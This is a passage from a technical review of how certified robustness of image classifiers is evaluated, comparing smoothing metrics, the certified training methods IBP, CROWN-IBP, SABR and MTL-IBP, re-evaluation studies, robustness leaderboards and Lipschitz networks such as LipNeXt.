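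Reporting the best result at each radius prevents a gain at large radii from hiding a loss at small ones when both come from the same noise level. But it also hides the poor accuracy of the σ = 1.00 classifier at small radii, because a classifier with σ = 0.25 supplies those results. A user who needs one classifier for all radii therefore still has to see the curve for each σ.

### Reporting the distribution of p_A

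For cases where the number of samples varies, Sun and colleagues recommend publishing the distribution of p_A, estimated with about 100,000 samples per image. For each value p, this gives the share of images for which the correct class has a probability of at least p. Anyone can then work out the certified accuracy for a different sample size without running the network again:

1. Choose a radius, a number of samples and a failure probability, such as 0.5, 100 and 0.01.
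2. Find the smallest p_A that would certify this radius. At σ = 1.00, it is 0.81.
3. Look up the share of images with at least this p_A. For the easy-images method, it is 31.6%.

With 100,000 samples and α = 0.001, the same classifier had a certified accuracy of 36.5%, so the cheaper certification loses about five points.

The proposed rule prevents rankings from changing with the number of samples. It ranks one classifier above another only if its share is higher at every p from 0.5 to 1. In the two-class example, neither classifier would rank above the other, whatever the sample size.

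At a fixed σ, however, the distribution of p_A is the certified accuracy curve with a different horizontal scale, because with many samples an image has a certified radius of at least r when its p_A is at least about Φ(r/σ). The distribution therefore adds no information about large and small radii. When two classifiers' curves cross, their distributions cross too, and the rule does not rank either classifier above the other. At σ = 0.50, for example, the easy-images classifier had the highest average but was the worst of those tested for p_A below 0.75.

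### Comparing certificates image by image

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2023), in *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness*, object to all such totals because an attacker may target one particular image. They compared three formulas for the certified radius of the same smoothed classifier: the simple formula of Cohen and colleagues (which uses only p_A), an earlier one from Bai Li's group, and a new one of their own. All three depend only on σ and the probabilities of the top two classes, so they could compare the formulas for every possible pair of probabilities without a data set.

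On ImageNet with σ = 1.00, the simple formula had the highest median radius, 1.57 compared with 1.20 for the new one. But the new formula gave the largest radius for 28% of the images. Since all three formulas use the same samples, computing all three radii for each image and taking the largest requires almost no extra computation. Taking the largest raised the share of images with a radius above 0.05 from 89% to 98%.

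The classifier's accuracy was 43%, so these shares probably refer only to correctly classified images. If so, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.05 rose from about 38% to 42%.

The comparison also left out Cohen and colleagues' full formula, which gives the largest radius that can be proved from the top two probabilities. With the same bounds on these probabilities, it would match or beat all three formulas on every image. Cullen and colleagues used the simple version because Cohen and colleagues had used it in their experiments. The image-by-image comparison showed a real weakness of that version, but the full formula alone would fix it.

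Comparing two networks in this way would show which images gain and which lose, provided that researchers publish the radius of every image. It would not always produce a ranking. Suppose three networks have these radii on three images:

| Network | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

B beats A on two of the three images, C beats B on two, and A beats C on two.

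### Combining accuracy and robustness in one score

Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023), in *Adaptive Certified Training*, propose a score that rewards both clean accuracy and robustness. They first cap each certified radius at a maximum, ε_max, and divide the average by ε_max. The score is the geometric mean of the result and clean accuracy:

score = √(clean accuracy × normalised average radius)

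Capping the radius at ε_max removes the problem of the unlimited average. By the area formula, the normalised average is the mean certified accuracy over all radii from 0 to ε_max, so it cannot exceed clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a constant classifier has a clean accuracy of 10%, a normalised average of 10% and a score of 10. The best network of Nurlanov and colleagues, with a maximum ℓ∞ radius of 8.8/255, had a clean accuracy of 64.63%, a normalised average of 41.20% and a score of 51.58.

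But their ordinary network, with a clean accuracy of 91.84%, scored only 0.14. The constant classifier would score about 70 times higher. The researchers computed the radii with interval bounds, which are very loose for ordinary networks, so the network's low score is partly due to the verifier.

The score also counts clean accuracy twice. Mislabelled images have a radius of zero, so the normalised average is already clean accuracy multiplied by the mean normalised radius of the correctly labelled images. Substituting this into the formula gives

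score = clean accuracy × √(mean normalised radius of correctly labelled images)

A network that labels half as many images correctly as another can make up for it with four times the mean radius on the images it labels correctly. Nothing about a particular use justifies this exchange rate.

The maximum radius also affects which network has the higher average. If we draw straight lines between the points of the first table, the mean certified accuracy up to 36/255 is 70.7% for LOT-20 and 67.8% for AOL Large. Up to 108/255, it is 56.8% for LOT-20 and 60.2% for AOL Large.

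### Choosing one radius in advance

Sun and colleagues recommend an evaluation in which researchers first fix a radius of interest and then build the best model for it. They point out that research on deterministic certificates already works this way. Hu and colleagues, for example, trained separate ImageNet networks for two ℓ2 radii. Their largest network for a radius of 36/255 had a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at that radius, while the version for a radius of 1 had accuracies of 41.0% and 22.4%, respectively.

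Comparing methods at a single radius makes the goal clear and prevents a gain at an irrelevant radius from deciding the comparison. But it assumes that someone knows the right radius, and the customary radii are not based on estimates of what attackers can do. It also ignores every other radius. At 0.5, an image with a certified radius of 0.49 counts as a failure, and one with a radius of 3 counts the same as one with a radius of exactly 0.5.

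If a user can estimate how often attacks of different sizes will occur, they can weight the curve accordingly:

expected guaranteed accuracy = ∫ c(r) × w(r) dr

where w(r) is the probability density of attacks of size r. Reporting one radius puts all the weight there, while the average certified radius weights all radii equally, however large. Even a rough estimate can settle a comparison. If every attack has a size of either 36/255 or 72/255, AOL Large gives a better guarantee than LOT-20 as soon as more than about 4% of the attacks are of the larger size.

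## Comparisons between certified training methods

Studies that use the same data set, norm and radius can still rank the same training methods differently. In the original publications, SABR's certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 was 2.5 percentage points higher than that of CROWN-IBP, an older method. Mao and colleagues retrained networks with both methods, and CROWN-IBP was 1.2 points ahead. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, then searched more widely for good training settings, and SABR led by 6.7 points.

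These reversals seem to come mainly from hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training. Some of them control the tradeoff between clean and certified accuracy.

### How the main methods work

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that is small when the correct class has a clear lead. To train for robustness, one would ideally use the highest loss anywhere in the ε-ball, but computing it is as hard as exact verification. An attack finds a loss that may be too low, while interval bounds give one that may be too high. The four methods that both studies compare use these two estimates in different ways:

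- **Interval bound propagation (IBP)** trains on the loss from interval bounds. The version of Gowal and colleagues also includes the loss on the clean image, with a weight κ that falls during training. A larger final κ favours clean accuracy.
- **CROWN-IBP** uses interval bounds for the inner layers and tighter linear bounds for the final scores. It also has a weight κ, and a second weight, β, sets how much the linear bounds count.
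- **SABR** attacks the image first and then computes interval bounds only for a small box around the adversarial example. Its main setting, τ, is the size of this box relative to the full ℓ∞ ball. A smaller box favours clean accuracy.
- **MTL-IBP** takes a weighted average of the two estimates, α × (interval loss) + (1 − α) × (loss under attack). A smaller α favours clean accuracy.

Suppose the loss for an image is 0.4 under attack and 3.0 with interval bounds. The MTL-IBP training loss is then 1.7 if α = 0.5, but 0.426 if α = 0.01. With the smaller α, loose interval bounds add little to the loss, so the network can fit the images better but becomes harder to verify.

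The training losses of SABR and MTL-IBP can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove that a network is robust. This does not affect the certificates, because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

Clean and certified accuracy trade off only beyond a certain point. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, Mao and colleagues found that putting less emphasis on interval bounds at first improved both. Reducing the emphasis further kept raising clean accuracy but sharply lowered certified accuracy.

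### Problems with the published comparisons

Training and certifying a network takes so much computation that most papers copy the results of earlier methods instead of running those methods again. The copied results were often produced with a different verifier, time limit or training schedule from the paper's own.

In the published results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP had a certified accuracy of 63.24% and IBP had 52.85%, but the MTL-IBP figure came from a complete verifier and the IBP figure apparently came from an incomplete one. A complete verifier certified 1.8 points more than interval bounds did on Mao and colleagues' own IBP network, so the weaker verifier could account for almost 2 points of the published 10-point lead.

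Researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with. A minor setting can change certified accuracy as much as a new method can. When Mao and colleagues varied only the penalty on large weights in IBP training for CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, certified accuracy ranged from 54.11% to 55.99%.

Another distortion comes from random variation between training runs. According to Mao and colleagues, earlier papers trained with three random seeds and reported only the best result. If results follow a normal distribution, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. For SABR on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the standard deviation was 0.62 points, so reporting the best of three would add about 0.5 points. MTL-IBP's published lead over IBP in that setting was also 0.5 points.

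Mao and colleagues also found faults in how earlier programs handled batch normalization. A batch normalization layer rescales the values inside a network using their mean and variance over the current batch of training images. The faults were:

1. When a batch is too large for the computer's memory, programs process it in smaller parts. Some programs computed the mean and variance separately for each part, which made them less accurate.
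2. Some programs used long-run averages when attacking an image but the current batch's values when computing the clean loss. The two losses then referred to slightly different networks, so combining them in one training step did not work properly.

Mao and colleagues fixed both problems by setting the batch normalization mean and variance once per batch. This let them add some clean loss to training, which they found could greatly improve both standard and certified accuracy at small radii.

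### The 2025 re-run

Mao and colleagues implemented all the methods in one program and trained the same seven-layer convolutional network, CNN7, with each. They tuned the settings for every method, used one random seed, and certified all the networks with the same verifiers and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy was higher than the published figure in most cases, and the older methods often gained the most.

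The table gives MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in percentage points of certified accuracy. The last two columns come from three training runs per method, which Mao and colleagues report in an appendix.

| Setting | Published lead | Lead in the re-run | Average lead over three runs | Standard deviation (IBP, MTL-IBP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 8.7 | 0.68, 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.28, 0.18 |
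| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.03, 0.06 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.10, 0.21 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 8.2 | 7.9 | 7.6 | 0.19, 0.21 |

MTL-IBP is clearly better on photographs at the small radii, where its lead is many times the variation between runs. In the other three settings, its lead is almost zero. At 8/255, the average lead of 0.24 points has a standard error of about 0.19, so chance could easily explain it. On MNIST at 0.3, both methods average 93.82%.

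Some rankings also changed. On MNIST at radius 0.3, SABR's published figure was 0.3 points higher than IBP's, but in the re-run IBP was 0.1 points ahead. CROWN-IBP had the lowest published figure of the four methods but tied with MTL-IBP for the highest in the re-run.

The main results of the re-run are probably slightly too high themselves. Counting TAPS and STAPS, the benchmark covers six methods in five settings. In 23 of these 30 cases, the main result, which uses one fixed seed, is higher than the average over three runs. Such an uneven split would be very unlikely if that seed tended to give no better results than the others. The seed probably gives better results because Mao and colleagues tuned the hyperparameters with it, which favours values that happen to work well with that seed.

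Mao and colleagues say that nobody can reliably separate the effect of fixing the programs from the effect of tuning, because the fixes also made new settings available for tuning. In their example, IBP on MNIST at radius 0.3 had a published certified accuracy of 93.10%. The same settings gave 93.18% in the new program, and further tuning raised this to 93.80%. But the published figure was the best of three runs, so these increases do not measure the two effects separately.

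A test with a smaller, five-layer network suggests that the choice of program can make a large difference to certified accuracy. With identical settings, IBP reached 92.88% in the new program and 81.81% in an earlier one. For MTL-IBP, the figures were 92.49% and 91.45%. However, the settings were tuned in the new program, which may have put the earlier one at a disadvantage.

### Why one network per method is not enough

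Mao and colleagues aimed for the highest certified accuracy and treated clean accuracy as secondary. Their CROWN-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 has a certified accuracy 3.1 points higher than the published network's and a clean accuracy 3.9 points lower. This may reflect a different choice in the trade-off between the two accuracies rather than a better use of the method.

The choice of tuning goal can decide which result counts as better. MTL-IBP's developers tuned it for the sum of clean and certified accuracy. At radius 2/255, their network had 80.11% clean and 63.24% certified accuracy, a sum of 143.35. The network of Mao and colleagues had 78.82% and 64.41%, a sum of 143.23, so it is slightly worse by that goal but better by the one Mao and colleagues used.

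Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare Pareto fronts. One network dominates another if it is at least as good in both clean and certified accuracy and better in at least one of them. A method's Pareto front consists of all its networks that no other network of that method dominates. For example, these are three SABR networks from their front for CIFAR-10 at 2/255:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
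|---|---|---|
| Highest clean accuracy | 83.10% | 60.03% |
| Middle of the front | 81.96% | 64.11% |
| Highest certified accuracy | 79.90% | 64.49% |

Moving from the last network to the middle one raises clean accuracy by 2.1 points and lowers certified accuracy by only 0.4 points. Gaining another 1.1 points of clean accuracy lowers certified accuracy by a further 4.1 points. Readers of a paper that reported only the last network would not see that the middle one offers a much better tradeoff.

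### The search for Pareto fronts

Kaulen and colleagues used an automatic search to find good settings for each method. It adjusts all the settings together, including the learning rate, the weight penalties, the length of each training phase and the radius used in training. The search works as follows:

1. Train networks with 10 random combinations of settings. Measure each network's clean accuracy and estimate its certified accuracy with a fast, incomplete verifier.
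2. Fit two statistical models that predict these accuracies for untried settings and estimate how uncertain each prediction is.
3. Choose the combination that should extend the Pareto front the most, train a network with it, and update the models.
4. Stop after 100 trials. Run the whole search three times with different random seeds and combine the results.
5. Certify the networks on the front with α,β-CROWN, a complete verifier, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. If several networks have nearly the same accuracies, certify only one of them.

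Each method therefore gets 300 trials on each benchmark, while Mao and colleagues needed up to 250. To avoid wasting trials on extreme trade-offs, the search also requires minimum accuracies, such as 60% clean and 40% certified on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

The next table compares the networks of Mao and colleagues with those Kaulen and colleagues selected from their fronts. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

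| Setting | Method | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 80.15% / 64.44% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% / 35.28% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
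| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 48.25% / 32.59% | 52.47% / 34.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 52.71% / 35.34% | 56.06% / 34.26% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% / 35.41% | 54.18% / 35.27% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77% / 19.82% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 28.44% / 22.14% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 30.58% / 20.96% | 42.10% / 27.42% |
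| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.97% / 27.73% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

In 10 of the 12 rows, the newer network dominates the older one, although some of the differences are tiny. The new program does not explain the gains, because when Kaulen and colleagues used it to train networks with published settings, they got roughly the published accuracies.

Kaulen and colleagues improved the results of the older method CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and they report a gain in clean accuracy of nearly 6 points over the best published result. In their table, one network has 76.78% clean and 59.86% certified accuracy, compared with 71.52% and 53.97% for a published one, so the gain is 5.3 points in clean accuracy and 5.9 in certified accuracy. Another of their networks matches the 57.11% certified accuracy of Mao and colleagues' network and has 10 points higher clean accuracy.

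The weight on the clean loss probably explains much of this. Mao and colleagues tried weights of at most 0.3. Kaulen and colleagues list three CROWN-IBP configurations for this setting, and in all three the weight stays above 0.6 until the end of training. They also left out loss fusion, a shortcut that makes CROWN-IBP faster but gave worse results on CIFAR-10.

### Different strengths of SABR and MTL-IBP

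SABR and MTL-IBP produce all of the best networks at the small radii. SABR reaches higher clean accuracy and MTL-IBP reaches higher certified accuracy, but the evidence for this difference is much stronger on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

On Tiny ImageNet, MTL-IBP's highest certified accuracy is 30.67%, compared with 28.86% for SABR. However, one SABR network has 42.10% clean accuracy and 27.42% certified accuracy, while the highest clean accuracy on MTL-IBP's Pareto front is 39.80%. A user who wants the highest certified accuracy would choose MTL-IBP, but one who cares more about clean accuracy might choose SABR.

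On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR has a clear advantage in clean accuracy. Its network with 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy is better on both measures than MTL-IBP's network with 81.54% and 62.82%. MTL-IBP's highest certified accuracy, 64.61%, is only 0.1 points above SABR's highest.

That difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. Kaulen and colleagues retrained the networks on their fronts for this setting with three seeds and found standard deviations of up to 0.5 points. After retraining, some networks dominated others from the same front, so a few had been on it only because of a lucky run. They count a difference from published results as significant only if it exceeds 0.5 points, and by that standard the two methods tie for the highest certified accuracy.

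### Little progress at 8/255

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the combined front includes networks from all four methods. IBP and CROWN-IBP do best at high clean accuracy, and SABR and MTL-IBP do best at high certified accuracy, but the differences are modest. MTL-IBP reaches the highest certified accuracy, 35.74%, which is 0.8 points above the 34.97% that *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* reported for IBP five years earlier, in 2021.

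Clean accuracy has improved more, though largely because of better settings. These networks have similar certified accuracies:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP, published in 2021 | 48.94% | 34.97% |
| IBP, tuned in 2026 | 52.59% | 35.09% |
| MTL-IBP, tuned in 2026 | 54.18% | 35.27% |

Tuning IBP accounts for 3.7 of the 5.2 points gained in clean accuracy, and switching to MTL-IBP adds only 1.6. Mao and colleagues had found a 5.8-point gap between the two methods. Their comparison correctly showed that certified accuracy was almost equal, but it made MTL-IBP's advantage in clean accuracy look much larger than it is.

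Kaulen and colleagues found a similar plateau on MNIST at a radius of 0.3. IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP all reached a certified accuracy of about 94%, and the search did not substantially improve on published results. They conclude that methods based on interval bounds have probably reached their limit on this benchmark and advise readers to treat claims of small advances with caution.

### Tuning on the test set

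Tuning settings on the test images tends to make the reported accuracy higher than the accuracy on new images. Kaulen and colleagues call this practice common in certified training and "clearly problematic". They followed it in their main experiments to compare their results with earlier ones, as did Mao and colleagues.

To test how much tuning on the test set matters, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a random fifth of the training images set aside for validation. They chose the settings by validation results and then measured accuracy on the test images. The fronts from test-set tuning always dominated those from validation tuning at 2/255, and almost always did at 8/255. They conclude that earlier work substantially overestimated how well these methods perform on new images. However, they show the gap only in plots and do not give its size, even in the appendix.

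A simple calculation shows roughly how much selection alone could add. Suppose that 300 networks are equally good on new images and that, for any two of them, the verifier certifies one but not the other on 10% of the 10,000 test images. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of √(0.10/10,000), or 0.32 points. Each score has a standard deviation of about 0.22 points around the common level, and the highest of 300 scores will be nearly three standard deviations above it. Choosing the best network would therefore inflate certified accuracy by about 0.6 points. The effect would usually be smaller in practice, because some settings are clearly worse and would not produce the highest score.

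The experiment may also exaggerate the effect. Setting aside a fifth of the training images leaves 40,000 instead of 50,000 to train on, which could itself lower accuracy. Researchers can avoid this by retraining the chosen networks on all 50,000 images, but the paper does not mention this step. The usage example for *CTRAIN*, the RWTH Aachen University software library used in the study, tests the saved network without retraining it.

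Tuning on the test set also favors methods that get more trials, because each trial is another chance of a lucky result. Every method in the 2026 study got the same number of trials. Comparisons with older results are less fair, since earlier researchers often did not say how they tuned their methods. A lead of 0.1 points over a published result is therefore not evidence of a better method. CROWN-IBP's gain of more than 5 points is too large for test-set tuning to explain. Kaulen and colleagues do not discuss whether tuning on a validation set changed the ranking of the methods.

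### How much the time limit matters

Complete verification can take far longer than the search. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the search took 237 hours and verifying the selected networks took more than 1,300. But on Tiny ImageNet, its search took 1,577 hours and verification took 208.

Kaulen and colleagues reduced the verification time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image and still got essentially the same Pareto fronts. At radius 2/255, this cut total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR, a six- to sevenfold reduction, although they describe it as more than tenfold. On Tiny ImageNet, they needed a limit of 250 seconds per image, which roughly halved the total time.

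In the appendix, most of the same networks remained on the front with the shorter time limit, but their certified accuracies were somewhat lower. A short limit is therefore enough for choosing between networks if they all have the same limit. Comparing a new result at 1,000 seconds with an old one at 100 would favour the new one.

The finding also covers only networks that had already done well with a fast, incomplete verifier, because the search used one to estimate certified accuracy. At 8/255, this estimate ranked the IBP networks on the front in the same order as complete verification. But at 2/255, the rank correlation for MTL-IBP was only 0.33, on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship.

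The search may have missed some good MTL-IBP networks. It used linear bounds and required a certified accuracy of at least 40%. Mao and colleagues' MTL-IBP network for 2/255 reached only 23.31% with somewhat looser linear bounds, so the search might have rejected it.

### Where the two studies agree and conflict

Both studies found that earlier papers had underestimated the older methods. They also found similar leads for MTL-IBP over IBP when each method is tuned for certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the lead was 8.4 points in the 2025 study and 8.6 in the 2026 study. At 8/255, it was 0.1 and 0.4 points, respectively.

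The two studies' results differ most for SABR on Tiny ImageNet, where its highest certified accuracy was 20.96% in the first and 28.86% in the second. Mao and colleagues mostly kept the published values for τ, the size of SABR's small box, and used 0.4 here. Kaulen and colleagues' search selected values of 0.001 to 0.002, which made the box hundreds of times narrower. SABR was therefore still undertuned in the first study, which was designed to correct undertuning. Mao and colleagues also simplified their network design for this data set to save computation, which may have contributed to the difference.

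Even the newer search may not have found the best settings for Tiny ImageNet. It allowed no value below 0.001 for SABR's τ or MTL-IBP's α, and the values selected for both were at or very near this limit, so smaller values might work better. The search also capped τ at 0.5, although Mao and colleagues had used 0.7 for SABR on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. This cap probably did little harm, since SABR's highest certified accuracy in the search, 34.96%, was almost the same as its average over three runs in the earlier study, 34.97%.

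The studies also differ on batch normalization. Mao and colleagues considered their corrections to it important. Kaulen and colleagues kept the conventions of earlier papers and mostly got equal or better results, though they said it was unclear whether the choice made a decisive difference. Good results therefore don't require the corrections, but neither study tested their effect by changing only batch normalization while tuning everything else equally well.

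Most of the evidence in both studies comes from one network design, small images and ℓ∞ perturbations. Kaulen and colleagues tried other network sizes on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. A wider version of CNN7 did very well, but smaller networks also appeared on the combined fronts. The study's limit of 300 seconds per image may have favoured the smaller networks.

Comparisons with newer methods have the same problem. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) adversarially train a "teacher" network, then train a second network on attacked images to match the teacher's class probabilities for the clean images. They also add the interval loss, as in MTL-IBP. They report the highest certified accuracy so far on several benchmarks. Neither re-evaluation includes this method, so a fair comparison would have to tune MTL-IBP and SABR just as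 thoroughly, choose settings on validation images, and train each method several times.

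## Leaderboards and comparisons across kinds of certificate

The methods in the previous section all train ReLU networks for ℓ∞ certificates. Comparing them with Lipschitz networks or smoothed classifiers is harder, because these families also differ in the norm, the certainty of the proof, the cost and often the training data. Three public rankings collect robustness results: a leaderboard in the survey by Li and colleagues, a website called RobustBench, and the VNN-COMP competition. They measure different things:

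| | Survey leaderboard | RobustBench | VNN-COMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it ranks | training methods with their certificates | trained networks | verifiers |
| Measure | certified accuracy | accuracy under attack | points for solved cases |
| Who sets the radius | the original papers | the maintainers | whoever proposes a benchmark |
| Who picks the test images | the original papers | the maintainers | whoever proposes a benchmark |
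| How current it is | papers up to August 2022 | still adding networks in 2024 | annual, latest in July 2026 |

### The survey leaderboard

Li and colleagues list the five highest certified accuracies from peer-reviewed papers for customary settings on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An asterisk marks probabilistic certificates. These are the entries for CIFAR-10 in the ℓ∞ norm:

| Rank | Radius 2/255 | Radius 8/255 |
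|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.2%, smoothing | 40.06%, Lipschitz |
| 2 | 63.8%, smoothing | 35.42%, Lipschitz |
| 3 | 60.5%, linear bounds | 34.97%, interval bounds |
| 4 | 54.12%, Lipschitz | 33.38%, linear bounds |
| 5 | 53.97%, linear bounds | 33.06%, linear bounds |

Smoothing takes the first two places at 2/255 and none at 8/255. The difference in norms probably explains this, since an ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of 0.43 to cover an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 and 1.74 to cover 8/255.

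The Lipschitz networks at the top of the second column avoid this conversion. Each unit outputs the largest difference between an input and its corresponding weight, plus a constant. If no input changes by more than ε, the output can't change by more than ε, and this still holds when such layers are stacked. The margin between two classes can therefore shrink by at most 2ε, so half the margin is a certified ℓ∞ radius.

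Lipschitz networks have kept their lead at 8/255. In 2026, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* left this setting out of its comparison of ReLU networks because Lipschitz-based methods were "the unquestioned state-of-the-art" there.

The survey's leaderboard lists 93.20% for MNIST at 0.3. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it lists 60.5% for the best deterministic certificate and 68.2% for smoothing. In 2025, Mao and colleagues called the survey's benchmark outdated, quoting its best figures for these two settings as 89% and 51% and pointing out that newer methods had passed 93% and 62%. The 89% and 51% probably come from the survey's own experiments, which re-ran more than 20 methods with one program. The newer 62% is also for deterministic certificates, and it is lower than the leaderboard's figure for smoothing.

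Li and colleagues evaluated deterministic and probabilistic certificates separately because they have different meanings and apply to different classifiers. Running one verifier on every network would not make the comparison fair. Networks trained for smoothing tend to have many unstable ReLUs, which makes them hard to certify with linear bounds, and networks trained for linear bounds recognise noisy images poorly.

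### RobustBench

Francesco Croce, Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues launched RobustBench in 2020. It ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack at a few fixed settings, such as an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. It uses the same attacks and images for every network. The table also lists each network's architecture and clean accuracy, and whether it was trained on extra data. The rules exclude classifiers whose predictions involve randomness, including smoothed classifiers.

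A network's place on RobustBench does not guarantee its robustness. Brau and colleagues report a record of 74% on CIFAR-10, for a network trained on 300 million generated images. The best certified accuracy mentioned so far in this report at the same norm and radius is about 42%. The gap of about 32 points does not measure how much robustness verifiers miss, because the two figures come from different networks.

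### VNN-COMP

In VNN-COMP, teams submit verifiers, and the organisers run them on equally priced cloud computers. Whoever proposes a benchmark chooses its networks, inputs, radii and time limits. The participants then vote on which benchmarks count towards the main ranking.

The main track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 cases. According to Ladner and colleagues, the winning program, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

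The score differs from certified accuracy in several ways. A program gets as many points for a counterexample as for a proof. The organisers rescale each benchmark's points so that the best program gets 100, which gives a benchmark with 12 cases as much weight as one with 1,080. Many cases, such as checks on networks that control power grids, don't involve image classification.

The image benchmarks also leave out easy images on purpose. For CIFAR-100, the proposers removed every image that a simple linear bound could certify. Another benchmark has ten images for each of six networks trained with MTL-IBP, including three that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle within 1,000 seconds. For one of these networks, only 1.32% of all test images were that hard, but they make up 30% of the benchmark. The share of solved cases is therefore a poor measure of the networks' certified accuracy.

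Scores from different years are not comparable either, because the benchmarks change. One of the organisers' ideas for future competitions is to include benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year. In 2026 they included a simple baseline, which runs a PGD attack and then computes linear bounds without splitting. It solved 46% of the cases and helps the organisers find benchmarks that have become too easy.

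### Current results for Lipschitz networks

LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues published in January 2026, has the highest certified accuracies for ℓ2 Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at most of the usual radii. Its layers multiply their inputs by orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. It combines information from neighbouring pixels by shifting some values by one position, which also preserves length. The whole network therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

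Earlier designs kept their matrices orthogonal with calculations that took a lot of compute at every training step. LipNeXt moves each matrix directly along the set of orthogonal matrices and uses an approximation that takes little compute for small steps, which let Hu and colleagues train networks with up to two billion parameters.

The next table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, the best earlier design at 36/255, on CIFAR-10:

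| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
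| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

LipNeXt's best certified accuracy at 36/255 is 11.1 points higher than that of BRONet trained without generated images, but little of this difference comes from the design. When the two models are about the same size and use the same data, LipNeXt leads by only 0.6 points. Adding generated images alone raises BRONet's certified accuracy by 7.7 points.

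The effect of network size also depends on the amount of training data. Without generated images, the larger network had lower scores at 72/255 and 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small data set, and they added the images to prevent it.

On ImageNet, these are the results at 36/255:

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
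| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% |

The largest LipNeXt network has about 23 times as many parameters as BRONet, and its certified accuracy is 3.6 points higher when neither uses generated images. Using generated images raises BRONet's certified accuracy by 3.1 points without adding parameters. At a radius of 1, LipNeXt reaches 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet, an earlier network with only 51 million parameters.

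Hu and colleagues ran their scaling experiments on 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes to save computation. The one-billion-parameter design had a certified accuracy of 30.0% at a radius of 1 on this subset and 21.1% on the full data set, so treating the subset figure as a standard ImageNet result would overstate its accuracy by almost nine points.

### The effect of training data

Very different designs can have similar certified accuracy when trained with generated images. Five earlier layer designs appear in both of Hu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparisons. Without generated images, their certified accuracies at 36/255 range from 61.4% to 70.6%, but these figures come from separate papers. With generated images, they range from 76.4% to 78.3%, and all come from a single study with networks of similar size. Differences in size and training, rather than the layers themselves, therefore probably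 explain much of the original 9-point spread.

Brau and colleagues report that generated images add up to 8 points of certified accuracy to Lipschitz networks. They also cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set added about 5 points. If that rate holds, a gain of 8 points is worth about as much as tripling the training set:

2^(8/5) ≈ 3.0

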